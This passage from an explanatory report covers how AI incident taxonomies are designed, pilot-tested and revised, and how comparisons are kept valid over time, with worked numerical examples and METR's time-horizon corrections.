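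A shared core doesn't guarantee correct labels either. If a research label depends on four facts and the officer gets each one right 95% of the time, all four will be right in only about 81% of cases (0.95⁴). If investigators later correct half of the mistakes, this rises to about 90%. A wrong fact can also make the triage and research labels wrong in the same way, so their agreement would be misleading. The hospital should therefore have an independent coder read a sample of files without seeing the recorded answers.

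The record will omit any fact that no field covers. Frase and Dixon's *AI Incident Collection* recommends gathering both structured and unstructured data. In a free-text description, the officer could mention that the odd figures on the other wards came from the same printer, even though nobody designing the form had thought of printers.

### Provisional labels

Most of the facts that researchers want aren't known in the first hour, whichever design an organisation chooses. Turri points out that an AI system's underlying behaviour and the cause of a failure are hard to work out from what people can observe. Staged reporting deals with this by collecting a few facts immediately and the rest on fixed dates. The EU's AI Act already allows an incomplete first report for high-risk systems. Dixon and Frase expect some information to emerge only after further investigation, and CSET recommends an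 independent agency to uncover it.

For the invented hospital, the record might develop like this:

| | 11 p.m. | Next morning | Eight months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients given a wrong dose | One confirmed; two wards unclear | One | One |
| Assistant | Running | Off | Running again after a repair |
| Cause | Unknown | Probably the assistant | Malfunction, according to the supplier's logs |
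| Outcome | Bleeding | Under treatment | Recovered |
| Triage label | Red | Amber | Closed |
| Research label | None | Provisional: malfunction, physical harm | Final: malfunction, physical harm, level 3 |

Each column needs a date, the name of the person who made the entry and the evidence behind it. New entries should never overwrite old ones. If the hospital kept only the last column, a manager might conclude that the officer overreacted by shutting down every ward, because the record would no longer show that two other wards had reported odd figures. Keeping both versions lets the hospital judge her decision by what she knew at the time, and the incident by what investigators later found.

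The "known" and "potential" labels in GMF, the taxonomy of technical causes, are a precedent. Paeth and colleagues say experts and editors can later upgrade or downgrade these labels. A database could easily record the date of each change, which would let researchers calculate how often a provisional cause still stands after an investigation.

Researchers can see false trends when they compare provisional labels on recent cases with final labels on old ones. Suppose staff provisionally label 30% of incidents each month as malfunctions, and investigators later reclassify a third of these as misuse, leaving a final share of 20%. A chart that combines last year's final labels with last month's provisional ones would show malfunctions rising from 20% to 30%, even if nothing had changed. Researchers can avoid this by comparing cases at the same age, for example by using the label each case had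 30 days after the first report.

Staged labels are possible only if the evidence is kept until it is needed. MeriTalk reports that participants at the NIST workshop saw a conflict between keeping evidence and protecting sensitive information, which may appear in the prompts, outputs and records of tool use that investigators want. The hospital could keep the full transcript under restricted access until the final label is settled, and give outside researchers only the coded facts.

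### When each design is worth its cost

| | Single taxonomy | Split, with crosswalk | Split, with second coding | Shared core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder time | Lowest | Little per case, plus building and updating the table | About 333 hours per 1,000 cases at 20 minutes each | Extra minutes on every form |
| Training | One codebook | Two codebooks | Two codebooks and usually two teams | One form, plus people who can write and test the rules |
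| Delay | Long forms slow triage | Almost none | Weeks or months for research labels | Triage waits for a few facts, research for the rest |
| Lost detail | Whatever coarse categories omit | Whatever the triage categories omit | Little, if the file is complete | Facts without a field |
| Typical error | An early guess becomes permanent | Triage errors plus translation errors | Two records disagree | One wrong fact affects both labels |

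A single taxonomy makes sense for an organisation with few incidents. Suppose a second codebook and its training take 100 hours. A clinic with 40 cases a year would spend only about 13 hours applying the second codebook, so most of the time would go on preparation. The clinic would do better to use a few broad categories and keep complete files that outside researchers can code.

A crosswalk is a good choice when each triage category fits inside a single research category, or when the original files are gone and only the labels remain. When some categories are clear and others ambiguous, it is usually better to translate the clear ones and recode the rest. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 cases have an obvious equivalent, and the crosswalk translates those correctly 98% of the time but the other 300 only about 71% of the time, for 90% overall. Recoding just those 300 takes 100 hours and raises the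 number of correct labels from 765 to about 853. Recoding the other 700 would take another 233 hours and add only about 47 correct labels, or one for every five hours of work.

Full second coding is easiest to justify for a small group of grave cases. Coding fifty deaths a second time would take about 17 hours, which is little time to spend on records that courts and legislators may rely on.

A shared core suits an organisation that controls its own reporting form and expects researchers to use most of its cases. If the extra questions take four minutes per case, they add about 67 hours over 1,000 cases. Second coding would take longer than that if researchers had to recode more than a fifth of the cases, at 20 minutes each. But the officer's time is more valuable at night than during office hours. If it is three times as valuable, the extra questions are worthwhile only if researchers would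 otherwise recode more than three fifths of the cases. At night, the officer should therefore answer only the questions that determine the response and leave the rest until morning.

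## How can a taxonomy be tested and revised without breaking comparisons over time?

The first version of a codebook will probably contain mistakes, and later versions will need categories for AI systems that did not exist when the first was written. Each change can make old and new figures impossible to compare. Testing the codebook before use catches many of the mistakes, and coding some cases under both the old and new versions shows how much a revision has changed the figures.

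### Testing a codebook

A codebook should go through six steps before anyone relies on it:

1. Ask the people who will use the labels what they need to know, then draft the definitions, rules and examples.
2. Choose 15 to 30 varied cases for a pilot, including near misses, thinly reported cases and cases that could fit two categories.
3. Have at least two coders label every case without consulting each other.
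4. Compare the labels category by category and have the coders explain each disagreement.
5. Rewrite the definitions that caused trouble.
6. Repeat the test on new cases, preferably with a coder who did not help write the codebook.

In step 4, the reason for a disagreement matters more than the score. If two coders read the same sentence of a definition differently, that sentence needs rewriting. If the incident report left out a fact they needed, a new definition won't help, and the codebook should specify when to enter "unknown". The last step needs new cases because the coders would remember the agreed answers to the old ones. Most of the new cases should come from a random sample, since agreement on hand-picked cases is a poor guide to agreement in daily work.

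Bieringer and colleagues followed most of these steps for their taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. They started with twelve calls to experts, each lasting 30 to 60 minutes, and removed duplicate questions before coding any incidents. But their retest covered only five cases. A category that applies to one incident in ten has a 59% chance of not appearing among five randomly chosen incidents, so a test of that size may not show whether coders can recognise it. Early feedback also showed that the taxonomy required information that the person reporting an incident might not have, or might not want to share outside the company, which agreement statistics can't detect.

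Software can check for labels that contradict each other. CSET's first taxonomy had a field for deaths and a severity scale on which any death should count as at least "severe". The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page lists eight fatal incidents out of 100, but only six "severe" ones, and its counts show that at most one incident could be rated "critical", the higher level. At least one fatal incident therefore has a severity label that breaks the taxonomy's rule, even though two people coded every case.

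### Testing triage on first-day evidence

Triage labels also need testing under realistic conditions. Testers take cases whose investigations have finished, remove all information that arrived after the first day, and give an officer perhaps ten minutes to choose a label. They then compare the label with the final finding. Well-known cases are unsuitable because the officer may remember how they ended.

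It is worth testing separately how much harm comes from the time limit and how much from missing evidence. Suppose three similar groups of officers each assess the same 50 cases, of which 20 turned out to be serious:

| Evidence | Time limit | Serious cases escalated (of 20) | Other cases escalated (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-day file | 10 minutes | 13 | 9 |
| First-day file | None | 14 | 8 |
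| Full file | None | 19 | 2 |

Removing the time limit saves one serious case, which could easily be chance, but providing the full file saves another five. This team should find out which facts in the full file made the difference and ask for them in the first hour, since it would gain little from faster officers.

The final finding is not always a fair standard for judging an officer. In the invented hospital case, the safety officer was right to choose red on the evidence she had, although some of it later proved misleading. Testers can therefore score each label twice, once against the final finding and once against the label an expert panel chooses from the same first-day file. The first score shows how well the scheme predicts serious cases, and the second shows how well the officer applied it.

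### Audit samples

Old cases can be used to test a taxonomy only if somebody investigated them, and triage staff mostly forward the ones that look serious. An organisation can fill this gap with an audit sample, a random share of its low-priority cases that it investigates as thoroughly as the urgent ones.

Suppose a team receives 1,000 reports, escalates and investigates 100, and audits 90 of the other 900:

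| | Reports | Investigated | Each case counts for | Malfunctions found | Estimated malfunctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 100 | 100 | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Low priority | 900 | 90 | 10 | 9 | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | 190 | | 69 | 150 |

Malfunctions make up 60% of the escalated cases and 36% of all investigated cases (69 of 190), but both figures greatly overstate their share of all reports. Each low-priority case had a one-in-ten chance of being investigated, so each one investigated counts as ten. With that weighting, malfunctions account for 150 of the 1,000 reports, or 15%. If triage staff later get better at spotting malfunctions, the weighted share will not rise just because they escalate more of them.

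The audit can also be used to estimate how many serious cases triage missed. If 3 of the 90 audited cases turn out to be serious, the best estimate is that 30 serious cases went into the low-priority pile. This estimate is very uncertain. The exact 95% interval for 3 in 90 runs from about 0.7% to 9.4%, or from 6 to 85 missed cases. A team can get more from the same effort by auditing borderline cases at a higher rate. If it audits 30% of these and 5% of the rest, each audited borderline case represents about 3.3 borderline cases, and each of the other audited cases represents 20.

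A computer should choose the cases, since staff would be tempted to pick the interesting ones. Investigators should not know which cases were low priority, because they may examine those less carefully. The team also has to keep the logs of low-priority cases until it has drawn the sample.

### Why AI taxonomies keep changing

Categories based on technical methods go out of date fastest, as happened to those created before the transformer, and new cases then accumulate under "other". Sidhu and colleagues say that preventing this without constant revisions that break comparisons is an open problem. Bieringer and colleagues' taxonomy does not cover AI agents, and by early 2026 they were already collecting feedback from another 20 experts to extend it.

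Pittaras and McGregor's taxonomy of technical causes, GMF, lets coders add to its lists. This avoids a large "other" category, but every addition changes the taxonomy. If coders create an "AI agent" category in 2025 and never reread earlier incidents, a chart will show no incidents caused by agents before 2025, even if some occurred.

CSET changed its taxonomy more thoroughly. McGregor (2021) announced the first version in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* in July 2021, after CSET had applied it to every incident in the database. On its single severity scale, a harm that nearly happened could get the same level as one that did. In the second version, which coders used from June 2022, CSET replaced this scale with separate judgements about tangible and intangible harm, and left severity to future versions of its framework. Researchers therefore cannot continue the old severity series with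 the new labels. They can convert the autonomy labels almost directly, provided they map "high" autonomy to level 1 and "low" to level 3.

The version names are also confusing, because the database calls the first edition CSETv0 and the second CSETv1. The introduction on the CSETv0 page describes that taxonomy as the second edition too, probably because someone copied the text from the CSETv1 page.

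The MIT AI Risk Repository began with 23 subdomains. In 2025 MIT added a 24th, on risks from interactions between AI agents, according to *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* also lists 24, after a later update that added nine more source frameworks. The AI Incident Database's list of taxonomies still gives 23, and the database's MIT labels have no category for multi-agent incidents, so searching by those labels won't find any.

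Adding a category can also change the figures for existing ones. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024) explains that a risk relevant to several subdomains goes into the most appropriate one. The new multi-agent subdomain may now be the best place for some older risks. Moving them would shrink other subdomains even if the risks themselves hadn't changed, but leaving them in place would make multi-agent risks look newer than they are.

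MIT's incident tracker went from 10 types of harm to 13. Because an incident can have several types, adding three did not require moving incidents out of the original ten. Researchers can still compare physical harm across the two versions if its definition stayed the same. But figures that combine the types can change. For example, an incident's highest severity level can rise but not fall when three more types count towards it.

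### Coding the same cases under both versions

Every label needs a codebook version, a date and a coder's name, and the original labels should stay in the record after a revision. If a language model did the coding, the record should also include the exact model and its instructions. The AI Incident Database has a separate set of labels from an individual CSET coder, so researchers can see one person's judgements as well as the combined result.

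Readers can tell from version numbers that two figures may not be comparable, but not how large the difference is. To measure it, coders label the same set of cases, called an overlap sample, under both the old and the new version.

Suppose an invented database receives several thousand incidents a year. Last year, under version 1 of its codebook, 10% of them counted as loss of control. Version 2 has a broader definition of the limits an agent can cross, but excludes actions that an attacker directed. This year the share is 15%. Coders take 500 of this year's incidents at random and label them under both versions:

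| | Version 2: yes | Version 2: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1: yes | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| Version 1: no | 18 | 422 | 440 |
| Total | 75 | 425 | 500 |

Under version 1, this year's share would have been 12% (60 of 500). The rise of five points therefore has two parts:

(15% − 12%) + (12% − 10%) = 3 points from the new definition + 2 points from other causes

The remaining 2 points of the rise may reflect a real increase, or only a change in what people report. Their size is also uncertain, because the estimated effect of the new definition depends on the 21 cases that changed label. The 95% interval for that effect runs from about 1.2 to 4.8 points, so the rest of the rise could be anything from about 0.2 to 3.8 points. A firmer estimate would require coding a larger sample.

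The new definition may also change the share more in some years than in others. Suppose the coders also label a sample of last year's incidents and find that version 2 raises loss of control's share only from 10% to 11%, because fewer people were using agents then. In that case, the share rose by two points under the old definition (10% to 12%) and by four under the new one (11% to 15%). Both increases are correct, and the database should publish both. Multiplying all the old figures by 15 ÷ 12 to match the new ones would give 12.5% for last year, which is wrong under either definition.

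When coders label the same cases under both the old and new versions of a taxonomy, their memory of the first label should not influence the second. Different people can apply the two versions, or the same people can wait a few weeks between them and code half of the cases with the new version first.

### Recoding the archive with a language model

An organisation can keep its figures comparable over time by having a language model recode every old case under the new version of the taxonomy. MIT's tracker, for example, can apply all 13 types of harm to old and new cases.

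*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used a model to apply one inclusion rule to several collections. It screened about 5,000 reports from the AI Incident Database and more than 4,500 from AIAAIC in the same way as its own news articles. To count as a report of an event, an article had to identify the main actor, the type of incident, the AI system, and a time or place. The rule makes the collections easier to compare, but it favours detailed reporting. If journalists named AI systems less often ten years ago, the rule will exclude a larger share of older incidents, and the number of incidents will appear to grow faster than it did.

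Old reports may also lack facts that nobody thought to record. If a new codebook asks which tools an agent could use, a model reading an article from 2019 should usually answer "unknown", but it may guess. The model may also have been trained on later articles about a famous case, and use a court's finding missing from the original report. Either problem can cause different errors in old cases than in new ones, and errors that differ in this way are the most likely to create a false trend.

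The best safeguard is to have people code a random sample from each period without seeing the model's labels. If the model labels 90% of recent cases correctly but only 75% of old ones, researchers should not trust a trend based on its labels without a correction. MIT states that its model agrees with the consensus of experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. Even if that is true on average, researchers would need separate figures for old and new incidents to judge the trend.

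### METR's correction of its time horizons

Measures of capability change in similar ways. METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its results on about 230 tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β measures how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and σ(0) is 50%, so the curve crosses 50% where *t* equals *h*.

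Until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation also included a penalty for large values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. The most capable models succeed at most of the tasks, so the data provide little evidence about the task length at which their success rate falls to 50%. A flatter curve that still fits their many successes reaches 50% at a longer task length, which makes the horizon too long. For weak models, the error tended to make the horizon too short. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

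Mixing figures from before and after the correction can lead to the wrong conclusion. Suppose the correction lowers a model's horizon from 10 hours to 8. A newer model with a corrected horizon of 10 hours is 25% ahead, but it looks no better in a chart that still has the old figure. METR could correct its estimates without retesting the models because it had kept their results on each task. Databases need to keep the facts behind their labels for the same reason.

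In January 2026, METR expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models, according to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of an early version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. The old figures were estimates for a different set of tasks, not mistakes, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* offers both versions, along with a dated list of changes.

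METR changed its testing software at the same time as its tasks, so it had to check which change affected its results. It ran three models on the new tasks with both the old and the new software and got nearly the same results, such as 116 and 119 minutes for OpenAI's o3. A database that adopts a new codebook and a new language model in the same month should also test each change separately.

A reasonable choice can affect a result more than a mistake does. After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, but using only METR's unpublished tasks would reduce it to about 7 hours. METR suspects the difference comes from a handful of tasks on which the model did unusually well. Incident researchers can do the same kind of check by recalculating a trend without the largest source of reports or with a slightly different definition.

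### The AI Incident Database's rules for new taxonomies

The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) sets out seven principles for deciding which outside taxonomies to accept. A taxonomy has to be relevant to the incidents and add something to the existing taxonomies. Its contributors should have expertise and document how they developed the categories. The definitions should be clear enough to settle disputes, and the categories should not blame the parties involved or promote a product. The contributors must accept the database's open licence.

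The other two principles, maintenance and compatibility with other systems, matter most for comparisons over time. The database gives preference to contributors who have already applied their taxonomy to the relevant incidents, will keep applying it to new ones, and will clarify any ambiguities. Its criteria also include a machine-readable format, a unique identifier for each category and, ideally, a way to translate the taxonomy's categories into those of other major taxonomies. Identifiers help with revisions if contributors never reuse them. When a definition changes, the category can keep its name but get a new identifier, so software won't combine the old and new labels by accident.

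Under the policy, continued maintenance is preferred but not required. That is realistic for work that depends on grants and volunteers, but it means that a taxonomy can stop growing while the database continues, as CSET's did. The policy also doesn't require contributors to measure agreement between coders, number their versions or code an overlap sample when they change a definition. Numbering versions would take almost no effort. Coding an overlap sample of 500 cases under both versions, at 20 minutes per case for each version, would take about 333 hours, so the database could reasonably require one only for changes that affect a category's existing labels.
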